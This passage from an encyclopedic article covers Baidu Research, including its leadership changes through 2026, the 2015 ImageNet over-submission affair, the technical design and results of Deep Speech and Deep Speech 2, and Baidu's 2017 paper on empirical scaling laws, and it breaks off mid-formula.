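# Baidu Research: the Silicon Valley AI Lab, Deep Speech, early scaling laws and Baidu's position on AI safety

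## What Baidu Research is and who has led it

Baidu Research (百度研究院) is the research organisation of Baidu, which runs China's leading web search engine. Robin Li, a former engineer at the search company Infoseek in Sunnyvale, California, founded Baidu with Eric Xu in 2000 and still runs it. He held a patent, filed in 1997, on ranking web pages by the number of links that point to them. Google's founders patented a similar method a year later, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Baidu listed in New York in 2005 and used its search profits to expand into maps, translation, cloud storage and, from 2012, artificial intelligence research. Outside China, Baidu Research is known mainly for the Deep Speech recognisers and a 2017 paper on how a model's error falls as its training data grow, both from a laboratory in California.

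The oldest part of the organisation is the Institute of Deep Learning in Beijing. Its director, Kai Yu, opened it in mid-2012 according to MIT Technology Review, though Baidu gives the year as 2013. Baidu put the institute's methods into voice search in November 2012, and recognition errors fell by a quarter. A similar change cut errors in reading printed text by almost a third. On 16 May 2014 Baidu announced a larger structure, Baidu Research, with three laboratories under it (Baidu, 2014). Two were in Beijing: the institute, which Baidu now officially called the Beijing Deep Learning Lab, and the Big Data Lab, which worked on large-scale data analysis. The third, the Silicon Valley AI Lab (SVAIL) in Sunnyvale, was new.

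Baidu Research's work relies on deep learning, which means training neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train it on a collection of examples, the training data, such as photographs labelled with what they show. The program runs a photograph through the formula, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions of times. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication of large tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images on screens, can do thousands of these multiplications at once. A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore care about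 generalization error, the error on examples the network did not train on, which they estimate using a test set of examples kept out of training.

### Andrew Ng's tenure

Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the online education company Coursera, to lead Baidu Research as chief scientist. Ng was best known for a project he had helped to start at Google in 2011. His team there trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 computers, and it learned to recognize cats and human faces from 10 million unlabeled images taken from YouTube videos. Ng brought Adam Coates from Stanford to direct the Sunnyvale laboratory. Coates had since led a student team that roughly matched the Google system with off-the-shelf GPUs for $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost.

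When Baidu hired Ng, it planned to invest $300 million and house up to 200 employees in Sunnyvale, according to the San Jose Mercury News's *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup, hires Andrew Ng* (2014). MIT Technology Review adds that the money was to last five years and would also pay for a product development office on the same floor as the laboratory. It reports that Ng wanted 70 researchers and systems engineers in the laboratory by the end of 2015, so the figure of 200 probably covers the whole site. Baidu also wanted a different sort of staff from that of the small Silicon Valley office it had opened in 2013, where, a former manager told the magazine, all of the 30 or so senior engineers and scientists were Chinese.

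Ng argued for working at a search company because it could combine data with computing power. In interviews at the time, he compared a neural network to a rocket engine and data to its fuel. A rocket with a big engine and little fuel won't reach orbit, he said, and one with a small engine and a full tank may not leave the ground. Baidu had the data and could buy the GPUs. He also argued, more practically, that faster training would let researchers try more ideas in a year. Training a new speech model took a week or more in 2014, and he wanted to halve that time.

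In 2014 Ng and Coates also said their main goal was software that learns without labelled examples, as a child does. But the laboratory's best-known results came from systems that used labelled examples. Deep Speech learned from thousands of hours of recordings that people had transcribed, and its success owed much more to the rocket argument than to the comparison with children.

### The ImageNet affair

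A year after Ng arrived, another Baidu team, led by Ren Wu, a scientist at the Institute of Deep Learning, brought the organisation its worst publicity. The team was competing on ImageNet, then the standard contest in image recognition. Entrants trained their networks on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then sent a server their guesses for 100,000 test photographs and received a score. The organisers kept the test labels secret. In May 2015 Wu's team reported an error of 4.58%, lower than Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%.

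The rules allowed two submissions a week. On 2 June the organisers announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, more than 40 of them within five days in March. They asked the team to stay away from the server and the contest for twelve months. Wu's team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu then reviewed the matter, said a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed Wu on 11 June.

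The limit exists because a test set measures generalization error only as long as nobody tunes a network to it. With 100,000 test images, chance alone shifts a measured error of 4.6% by about 0.07 percentage points in either direction. If a team submitted 200 equally good networks with independent luck and published only the best score, it would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect of luck, because networks from one team tend to fail on the same pictures, but it also leaves out the advantage a team gains by using extra submissions to choose the settings that score best on the test. Baidu's network was certainly among the best of its day, but its score could no longer show whether it was the best.

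### Ng's departure and the Sunnyvale laboratory after him

Ng announced his resignation on 22 March 2017 in an open letter. He wrote that Baidu's AI group had grown to about 1,300 people, including 300 at Baidu Research, and had produced two business units, one for self-driving cars and one for conversational assistants. He made no complaint about Baidu and said he wanted to help spread AI throughout society, which he thought he could do through new companies and further research as well as inside big firms. Within a year he had started Deeplearning.ai, which sells courses; Landing AI, which builds systems for manufacturers; and an investment fund for AI start-ups.

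The Sunnyvale lab lost its other early leaders around the same time. Coates went to the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Bryan Catanzaro, whom Ng had hired from the chipmaker Nvidia, had already returned there, where he became vice president for applied deep learning research. Awni Hannun, first author of the original Deep Speech paper, later worked at Facebook and Apple. Greg Diamos, who worked on both the speech systems and the 2017 scaling paper, helped found MLPerf, an industry benchmark for the speed of AI hardware, and then the start-up Lamini. Dario Amodei, the best known of the alumni, joined in late 2014 and stayed for about a year. He left for Google, then led research at OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive.

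The laboratory continued after they left. The scaling paper appeared nine months after Ng's departure, and SVAIL was still listed among Baidu Research's laboratories in January 2018, when two more were added, for business intelligence and for robotics and autonomous driving. Researchers in Sunnyvale went on to publish on speech synthesis, simultaneous translation and, in 2023, the design of mRNA molecules for vaccines, by then under the name Baidu Research USA. It is harder to establish what became of SVAIL as a separate unit. Baidu still employs AI researchers in America. *消息称 DeepMind 核心成员 Qiyin Wu 已加入百度* (杨, 2026), a news item from September 2026, relayed a report that Qiyin Wu, a former Google DeepMind engineer, had joined the company to work on its large models from the United States. The item does not link him to any laboratory, so it is poor evidence that Ng's old group survives in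 any form.

### Haifeng Wang

After Ng left, Baidu's AI work was centred in Beijing under Haifeng Wang (王海峰), a specialist in machine translation. The business reporter 王 (2026) describes his career in *李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*. Wang joined Baidu in 2010, worked on search, the news feed and language technology, and helped to set up the Institute of Deep Learning. In 2017 Baidu combined its AI teams into the AI Technology Platform Group and put him in charge. From the end of 2018 he also ran the company's basic engineering, and in 2019 he became chief technology officer. He also became head of Baidu Research and chair of the Technical Strategy Committee, an internal council of senior engineers. In 2023 he led the development of ERNIE Bot, Baidu's competitor to ChatGPT.

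No one at Baidu, including Ng, had previously been in charge of so much of its AI work. The arrangement lasted until 25 November 2025.

### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

On that day Baidu created two departments for large models, both reporting directly to Robin Li. The Foundation Model R&D Department builds general-purpose models, and the Applied Model R&D Department tunes specialised ones for Baidu's own products and customers. Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025) names their first heads as Wu Tian and Jia Lei, both long-serving Baidu engineers. *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？* (任, 2026) reports that Baidu broke up a single technology platform group to form the two departments.

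Six months later, in May 2026, Baidu created the Model Committee above the two departments. The committee coordinates their research and also reports to Li. Baidu described its members as young researchers with a deep understanding of large models, according to 李 (2026) in the *China Entrepreneur* article *百度，站在十字路口*.

The foundation-model department soon had a new head who fitted that description. Sun Tianxiang (孙天祥), born in 1997, took over on 1 July 2026 and joined the committee at the same time. As a doctoral student at Fudan University in Shanghai, he had led the development of MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot with openly available code, and he had then founded a start-up. 雷峰网's *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*, published a week after he started, reports that Baidu had earlier held talks with other candidates, including Lin Junyang, who had recently left Alibaba. The article also includes one anonymous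 insider's opinion that bears on Ng's old argument about fuel and on the data advantage that had helped attract him to Baidu. The company had long counted the text from its search engine and publishing platform as an asset for training models, but the insider said that some of it had become a burden at higher levels of ability.

In August 2026 王 wrote that Wang had kept his three titles (chief technology officer, chair of the Technical Strategy Committee, head of Baidu Research) but had less authority. Pandaily confirms the titles as of November 2025. It does not mention a loss of authority, but the reporting lines it describes imply one, since Wang had led the development of ERNIE Bot and no longer had the model departments under him. 凤凰网's *百度BMU引入北美神秘大神，原DeepSeek研究员出任文心多模态负责人* (2026) reports that Baidu renewed the committee's membership at the end of July 2026 and brought in Sun and several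 other engineers in their thirties or younger, but it does not name the chair. Whether Wang still chaired the committee after that is less certain, because only 王's August article supports it.

Li's motives are a matter of opinion. 王 thinks Li was dissatisfied because Baidu had spent heavily on research and seen too little revenue in return, and because Wang was stronger on technology than on commerce. The figures in the article make this plausible. Baidu spent more than 100 billion yuan on research over ten years, while annual revenue rose only from 124.5 billion yuan in 2021 to 129.1 billion in 2025. But the article quotes neither Li nor Wang on this, and the same accounts show that AI businesses brought in 40 billion yuan in 2025 and that a decline in traditional advertising offset their growth. In June, 李 offered a milder explanation, that Li wanted technical judgements to reach him through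 fewer layers.

Li himself has cited efficiency. In a public conversation at Baidu's annual conference in November 2026, he said one of the company's mistakes was at first letting each business unit train its own models. Baidu later gave the job to a dedicated team, which he said worked better and scattered fewer resources, according to 第一财经's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑 组织效率与资源分散挑战* (2026). This explains why Baidu would centralise model training, but not why the central team should answer to the chief executive rather than the chief technology officer. The press is guessing about the reason for that reporting line.

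The new structure has not changed since the summer, but some of its staff have. Sun recruited a specialist in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, from a North American laboratory. Baidu gave only a nickname for the recruit, who is probably the same Qiyin Wu. Wei Haoran, a former researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, moved his team into the department to lead its work on models that handle images as well as text. Jia Lei still headed the applied-model department on 12 November, when he presented two new models at the conference, according to 赵 (2026), in *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型*.

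Wu Tian, by contrast, has left Baidu for the machinery maker Sany. *百度集团副总裁吴甜，已离职* (可, 2026) reports that she stopped running the foundation-model department in May and then became deputy head of Baidu Research. A Baidu public relations manager confirmed her departure on 29 October. *百度李彦宏最新判断：人工智能的下一幕是智能组织* (红星资本局, 2026) describes her as still in charge of the department when she left, which cannot be right if Sun had held the post since July. The same article cites media reports that Liu Jing, who led the later training stages of the ERNIE models, left in early November. Wu's departure leaves Wang without the deputy he gained in the spring. The research organisation he heads is now separate from the departments that build Baidu's main models.

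## Deep Speech: learning to transcribe speech end to end

The Sunnyvale laboratory published Deep Speech in December 2014, seven months after opening. Speech recognisers at the time were chains of separately built parts, as the survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes. One part turned the sound into measurements, such as the power at each frequency. An acoustic model scored how well each short slice of sound matched each phoneme, the unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another. People speak at different speeds, so the acoustic model relied on a hidden Markov model, which steps through a series of unseen states (here, parts of phonemes) and can stay in each for any number of slices. A pronunciation dictionary mapped phonemes to words, and a language model estimated how probable each string of words was. Finally, a search program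 combined the scores and picked a sentence.

Engineers trained the acoustic, pronunciation and language models separately and compiled the dictionary by hand, as *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) points out. An improvement in one part did not necessarily improve the transcript. Neural networks had already made recognisers more accurate, but mostly by replacing the acoustic model while the other parts stayed the same.

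End-to-end learning means training one network to go from raw input to final output, with no hand-built stages between them. In *Deep Speech* (2014), Hannun, Case and colleagues trained a network to convert sound to letters without phonemes or a pronunciation dictionary. Alex Graves and Navdeep Jaitly had published a similar system earlier that year, with a more elaborate network. The Baidu team chose a simpler network that ran fast on GPUs, and used the time saved to train it on far more data.

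### From sound to letters

The network's input is a spectrogram, a table of the power in each frequency band at each moment. Each column covers 20 milliseconds of sound, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds. The columns pass through five hidden layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of parameters, sets negative results to zero and caps the rest at 20. The first layer takes a column and five to nine neighbours on each side. The next two layers process each moment separately.

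The fourth layer is recurrent, meaning that its output at one time step feeds into its calculation for the next. It is also bidirectional, with half of its units processing the utterance forwards and the other half backwards, so its output at any time step can depend on the whole utterance. A fifth layer combines the two directions. For each time step, the output layer then gives a probability for each of 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

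Training such a network is awkward because a transcript gives the letters of an utterance but not their timing. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training loss that Graves and three colleagues introduced in 2006, removes the need to know it. An alignment assigns one symbol to each time step. To turn an alignment into text, the program merges each run of identical symbols into one and then deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues use the word "see" as an example. With an underscore for the blank, one alignment over ten time steps is

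s _ _ e e _ e e _ _

Merging the runs leaves s _ e _ e _, and deleting the blanks leaves "see". The blank between the two e's is necessary, because without it they would merge and the word would become "se". Many other alignments also produce "see", 924 of them over ten steps. CTC multiplies the probabilities of the symbols along each alignment and adds up the products:

P(c|x) = Σ (over alignments that collapse to c) Π (over time steps t) P(aₜ|x)

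Here x is the audio, c the transcript and aₜ the symbol at step t. The loss is −log P(c|x), so training raises the total probability of all the correct alignments without anyone having to choose one. Real speech has too many alignments to list. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017), a tutorial by Deep Speech's first author, gives a figure of about 10⁴⁰ for a transcript of 50 letters over 100 time steps. The program avoids listing them by merging partial alignments that have reached the same letter of the transcript at the same step, so the work grows only with the number of steps times the number of letters.

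CTC falsely assumes that, given the audio, the symbol at each step is independent of the symbols at all other steps. Hannun notes that if someone says "triple A", both "triple A" and "AAA" are correct transcriptions, but a CTC network cannot use the first letter of its output to decide what the second should be. It therefore learns spelling and word order less well than a model without that restriction.

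### What the language model repairs

Left to itself, the Deep Speech network made mistakes that sounded right. One of its outputs was "what is the weather like in bostin right now". Many such errors fell on words that were rare or absent in the training speech, which contained at most 3 million utterances. Text is much easier to collect, so Hannun and colleagues trained a separate language model on 220 million phrases from the web, with a vocabulary of 495,000 words. It was an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it. The final transcript is the one that maximises

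Q(c) = log P(c|x) + α log P_lm(c) + β word_count(c)

P(c|x) comes from the network and P_lm(c) from the language model. The weight α sets how much the language model counts. Because each extra word lowers P_lm(c), the score would favour transcripts with too few words, and the bonus β offsets this bias. The researchers tuned both weights on held-out speech.

Suppose the network gives "bostin" twice the probability of "boston", while the language model gives the sentence with "boston" a thousand times the probability of the one with "bostin". The network's score then favors "bostin" by log 2, or 0.7, and the language model's favors "boston" by 6.9α, so "boston" gets the higher total whenever α is above 0.1. The program couldn't score every possible sentence, so it used a beam search, which moves through the utterance and keeps only the best partial transcripts, typically 1,000 to 8,000.

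Deep Speech relied on a separately trained language model, which is hard to reconcile with the name "end to end". A peer reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published Deep Speech 2 in 2016, made this objection and also saw little novelty in the work. The objection is fair, because Prabhavalkar and colleagues define an end-to-end recogniser as one that avoids separately obtained sources of knowledge, and only Deep Speech's step from audio to letters meets that definition.

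### Noise, headphones and two GPUs

The laboratory had access to 2,380 hours of transcribed English from public collections. It recorded another 5,000 hours of 9,600 people reading aloud.

To make the system cope with noise, the researchers added noise to clean recordings, which works because sounds add together in the air. The network could have memorised a short, repeated noise track and subtracted it, so they layered many short clips from public videos instead. They rejected clips whose frequencies differed too much from those of real background noise. The network trained on the same 7,000 or so hours of speech 15 to 20 times, with new noise each time, which produced over 100,000 hours of different audio. People also change their voices involuntarily in noisy places, which is known as the Lombard effect. The team captured this by playing loud noise through headphones while people spoke,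 which kept the noise out of the recordings.

All this audio required fast training. Each GPU processed many utterances at once, grouped by length to limit padding. The team also split single utterances in half by time across two GPUs, because splitting the recurrent layer by direction would have meant moving a lot of data between them. One GPU ran the forward calculation from the start of the utterance, while the other ran the backward calculation from the end. When both reached the middle, they exchanged results, and each then ran the other direction over its own half. A full pass over 2,300 hours of speech took a few hours.

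### The results of 2014

The standard test was Hub5'00, a set of recorded telephone conversations with an easier part (Switchboard) and a harder part (CallHome). Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0% on the full set, compared with 18.4% for the best earlier published system. The team got this result by averaging the outputs of four networks trained on 2,300 hours of speech, whereas the older system had used 300 hours. When Deep Speech was trained on the same 300 hours, its error rate was 25.9%. Some competitors had published results only for the easier part, and the best of these was 10.4%. Deep Speech's error rate on that part was about 12.7%, if the full score is the plain average of the two parts. The results were good evidence that a simple network could outperform the old pipeline, but that it needed much more data to do so.

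The team built its own test for noisy speech, with 100 noisy and 100 clean utterances from 10 speakers. The noisy utterances were recorded in places such as a crowded cafeteria and a car in the rain. Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1% on these, compared with 30.5% for Google's system, the best of the four commercial systems tested. Both had an error rate of 6.6% on the clean utterances.

The team built the test set itself, so the results can show only that its system works better under the conditions it chose. Those conditions centered on background noise, the same problem the team had designed its training data to solve. The test set also had only ten speakers. The test favored the commercial systems in one respect, because the team counted only utterances for which every system returned some text, and the commercial systems sometimes returned none. The team's comparison of two of its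 own networks is more informative about the method. Both were trained on the same 5,000 hours of speech, but the one trained with added noise had an error rate of 22.6% on the noisy utterances, compared with 28.7% for the other. On clean speech they hardly differed.

### Deep Speech 2

A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai et al., 2015) described a larger system for both English and Mandarin. Dario Amodei is listed first among the 34 authors because the list is alphabetical. The best English network had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and 100 million parameters. Its error rate on a varied internal test was 13.6%, compared with 24.0% for the original Deep Speech.

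Deep recurrent networks are hard to train, and two techniques helped. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each unit to a standard average and spread, calculated over a batch of examples. Doing this separately at each time step brought no benefit. The team's sequence-wise version calculates the average and spread over every time step of every utterance in the batch, and rescales only the input from the layer below, not the input from the neighbouring time step. In a nine-layer network it cut the error on held-out speech from 10.8% to 9.5%, though it made the shallowest network slightly worse.

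The other technique, SortaGrad, presents the utterances from shortest to longest in the first pass and in random order afterwards. A long utterance has a higher CTC loss than a short one, because its probability is a product of more factors, and can push an untrained network's parameters too far. SortaGrad cut the error from 12.0% to 10.8% without batch normalisation, but only from 9.8% to 9.5% with it.

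Training one of these models would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, but the laboratory did it in three to five days using 8 or 16 GPUs. Each GPU held a copy of the network and used its own share of the batch to compute gradients, which indicate how every parameter should change. The GPUs then summed their gradients and all made the same update before continuing. This method, called synchronous training, is easier to debug than letting each GPU update at its own pace, because a repeated run gives the same result.

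The summing operation, all-reduce, can take longer than the calculation itself. Baidu wrote its own version of a known method that arranges the GPUs in a ring. Each GPU splits its gradient into as many pieces as there are GPUs. The GPUs pass these pieces round the ring one at a time, each adding its own numbers before passing on the sum. After one trip round the ring, each GPU holds one fully summed piece, and a second trip copies these pieces to all the GPUs. Each GPU sends less than twice the size of the gradient, however many GPUs there are. With 8 GPUs, all-reduce took 41 minutes in one pass over the English data, compared with 13.6 hours using the standard OpenMPI library.

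The English training data totaled 11,940 hours and the Mandarin data 9,400. Some of it began as long recordings with unreliable transcripts. An existing CTC network aligned the transcripts with the audio. A program then cut the audio where the network output long runs of blanks, which usually mark silence, and a filter removed bad matches. For the English data, this reduced transcript errors from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the examples.

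Mandarin was a better test of the end-to-end idea than English. The main change to the network was an output layer of about 6,000 characters instead of English letters. The system used no pronunciation dictionary and did not treat tones explicitly. A version built for live use had a character error rate of 6.1%, compared with 5.8% for the research system. With ten people speaking to the server at once, it typically returned a transcript 44 milliseconds after each person finished.

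### Machines and people

Amodei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the English test sets. Two workers transcribed each clip, and only the better transcript counted. The table shows word error rates as percentages.

| Test set | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal 1992 | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
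| Wall Street Journal 1993 | 6.94 | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, clean | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, other | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Commonwealth accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| CHiME, no noise | 6.30 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| CHiME, real noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
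| CHiME, simulated noise | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The system made fewer errors than people on four of the eleven test sets. All four consisted of clean speech read aloud from newspapers or books, and the training data included many hours of both kinds. In real noise, the system made almost twice as many errors as people did. The workers it was compared with were ordinary careful listeners, not professional transcribers.

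In Mandarin, the system had a character error rate of 3.7% on 100 short voice queries, compared with 4.0% for five people working together, a difference of probably only a few characters. The system's lead over a single person on 250 queries was more convincing: its error rate was 5.7%, and the person's was 9.7%.

### Error against hours of data

The team also trained one network design, with 68 million parameters, on random fractions of the English data.

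| Share of data | Hours | Error, regular speech (%) | Error, noisy speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 10% | 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 20% | 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 100% | 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law in which the error falls by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. From 1,200 to 12,000 hours, the error did fall by about that much, 39% on regular speech and 41% on noisy speech, but from 120 to 1,200 hours it fell by 53% and 55%. An exact power law would give the same percentage at every step, so the gains were slowing, possibly in part because the size of the network was fixed. In a separate experiment on the full data, going from 70 to 100 million parameters cut the error on regular speech from 8.4% to 7.7%. Five points from one design are too few to establish the shape of the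 curve, which the laboratory measured much more thoroughly in its 2017 scaling paper.

### What lasted

The all-reduce code spread quickly. In early 2017 Baidu published an article on the ring method and a modified copy of TensorFlow, Google's software for training neural networks, that used it. Uber traces the algorithm to a 2009 paper by Pitch Patarasuk and Xin Yuan, so Baidu's contribution was to bring it to deep learning. Baidu's design joined TensorFlow's collection of contributed code, according to *Scalable Distributed DNN Training using TensorFlow and CUDA-Aware MPI* (2018). *Horovod* (2018) describes how Uber's engineers built their own training package on Baidu's draft code, then replaced that code with a faster version of the ring method from Nvidia. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, based an open-source speech recogniser on Deep Speech, according to *Training for Speech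 Recognition on Coprocessors* (2020).

The laboratory soon began testing alternatives to CTC. In *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Battenberg, Chen and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that CTC had simplified only training, since producing a transcript still required a massive language model. They compared CTC with two designs in which each letter can depend on the letters before it. On the easier part of Hub5'00, the new designs had error rates of 8.5% and 8.6% without a language model, while CTC had 9.0% with one. On Baidu's own test set, with a language model added to each, all three had error rates between 16.4% and 16.5%, so the new designs were simpler but about equally accurate. One of them also sometimes turned silence into repeated words.

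Speech recognition has since moved in that direction. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with figures updated to March 2026. In the most accurate open systems, an encoder processes the sound and a transformer decoder, the kind of network used in chatbots, writes the text piece by piece, taking into account what it has already written. The top system, from Cohere, has an average word error rate of 5.4% on short English recordings. The best CTC system averages 7.4% and ranks 34th, but transcribes about five times as much audio per second.

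Differences in encoders and training data affect that ranking. *WaxalNet* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison by testing both kinds of decoder on 19 African languages with the same pre-trained encoder. The transformer decoder had an average word error rate of 31.5%, compared with 35.0% for CTC. On a single processor thread, however, CTC ran about four times faster than real time and the transformer four to five times slower. CTC therefore remains in use where speed matters or memory is limited, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, offers both kinds of decoder. Its encoders first learn from recordings without transcripts, much as Ng and Coates had hoped in 2014.

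CTC systems also still benefit from a separate language model. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, Zolkepli (2026) adapted recent recognisers to 50 languages with little recorded speech. Adding a word-based language model to three CTC systems cut their character error rates by a further 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

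## Predicting error from the amount of data: the 2017 scaling paper

The Deep Speech 2 experiments suggested that error falls along a regular curve as training data grow, but they covered one network design and one task. In December 2017 nine Baidu researchers published a much broader test. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. A learning curve here is generalization error plotted against the size of the training set, not against training time. The team fitted each curve with a power law:

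ε(m) = α m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, ε is the error and α sets the height of the curve. The exponent β is negative because error falls as data grow. Taking logarithms gives log ε = log α + β log m, so on logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope β. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^β, whatever the size of the training set.

Real learning curves follow this formula only in the middle. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet, this small-data region lasted until the network had about 25 photographs of each kind of object. The power-law region comes next. Eventually the curve should flatten at the irreducible error, which more data can't remove, for instance because some labels are wrong or the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The Baidu team reached this error only on toy problems,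 so they expected the third region on real tasks but hadn't observed it.

### How the team measured the curves

The researchers shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, or shards, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on). The largest shard was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They scored every network on a single validation set that shared no examples with any shard.

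On the smallest shard, the researchers tried networks of many sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For each larger shard, they enlarged the previous best network, tried several candidates near the new size, and again kept the best. In most cases they also searched over training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The best result on each shard gave one point on the learning curve. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest single runs took six weeks.

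The search over network sizes took a lot of compute, but a network of fixed size would have given the wrong curve. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A curve drawn from either would have flattened because the network was too small, long before more data stopped helping larger networks. The Deep Speech 2 table had this weakness, since it used the same size of network for every amount of data.

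### The exponents

The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents by arithmetic.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language model, words | Cross-entropy | about −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Language model, characters | Cross-entropy | about −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
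| ImageNet | Wrong first guess | −0.309 | 19% | 9.4 times |
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | about −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Theory | Various | −0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| Theory | Various | −1 | 50% | 2 times |

Coin tossing shows where a theoretical value such as −0.5 comes from. If you estimate a fair coin's chance of heads by counting, you will be off by about 4 percentage points on average after 100 tosses and about 2 after 400, so four times the data halves the error. Hestness and colleagues proved this case in an appendix. By the measures in the table, error fell much more slowly than this on all of their real tasks.

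For the word-based language model, doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^−0.066, a cut of about 4.5%. Halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much data (2^(1/0.066)). The largest run used 40% of a billion-word collection, so halving its loss would require more than ten trillion words. On ImageNet, halving the loss takes only 9.4 times as much data.

These factors are less certain than they look. The team's appendix lists an exponent of −0.070 for a second kind of word model, and that small change lowers the factor from 36,000 to 20,000. The calculation also assumes that the loss can keep falling toward zero, but nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so halving the loss may be impossible however much data is used.

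The exponents also don't rank the tasks by difficulty. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Halving it from 4 to 2 raises the typical probability from 1.8% to 13.5%, a much bigger change than "half the error" suggests. Even on a single task, the exponent depends on how error is measured. When the researchers counted an ImageNet answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, the exponent went from −0.309 to −0.488, close to the −0.5 that theory predicts.

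### Does a better design change the slope?

Hestness and colleagues claimed that a better architecture lowers α but does not change β. The two speech systems they compared, Deep Speech 2 and a network with an attention decoder, had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. For word models, they compared networks of LSTM units, a standard recurrent design, with recurrent highway networks, a quite different design, and again found nearly parallel lines. Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, lowered the error of the character models by about 5% and barely changed the slope.

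With slopes this shallow, lowering the line slightly reduces error as much as adding a lot of data. At an exponent of −0.094, a 5% reduction in error is equivalent to training on about 1.7 times as much text. Parallel lines would also save computation, because a team could compare designs on a small shard of the data and expect the winner to stay ahead at full scale, provided the shard was large enough to be in the power-law region.

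The evidence for the claim was thin, though. Only the word and speech experiments compared different architectures, all of them recurrent. The image experiments used one family of networks, and none of the experiments included the transformer, which Google researchers introduced the same year.

The second claim was that the best network grows more slowly than the data. Its parameter count also followed a power law, with exponents from 0.573 for images to 0.92 for one set of character models. Two of the word models had an exponent of 0.69, which means that ten times as much text requires about five times as many parameters. The speech experiments covered too few network sizes to give a reliable exponent.

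In every domain, the largest runs tended to have errors above the line. Word models began to do so at 10% of the billion-word collection and character models at 2%. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. That is decent evidence for their explanation, but attributing every departure to tuning could hide a real bend in the curve. Some of the largest networks would not fit in a GPU's memory. The translation exponent, −0.128, is the least well supported in the table because Hestness and colleagues obtained it by projecting the curve forward.

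"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" argued that faster chips should bring predictable gains, since more computation allows larger networks and more data, but it did not fit error against the number of operations.

### Did Baidu discover scaling laws?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. Arguments about who discovered scaling laws often treat four claims with different histories as one.

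The idea that error follows a power law in the amount of data predates Baidu's paper. Hestness and colleagues credit Shun-ichi Amari and co-workers, who derived such laws mathematically in 1992. They also cite Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who in 2001 trained programs on up to a billion words to choose between easily confused words, and whose results appear to follow a power law. Baidu's contribution was to find the pattern in four fields with one method, and to show that the measured exponents were usually much smaller than theory predicted.

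The claim about model size is that error also falls as a power law in the number of parameters when data are plentiful. The Baidu paper reported which size was best for each amount of data, which is a different matter. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put both quantities into one formula. Leaving out a correction for very small scales, it is

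error = a m^(−p) + b N^(−q) + c

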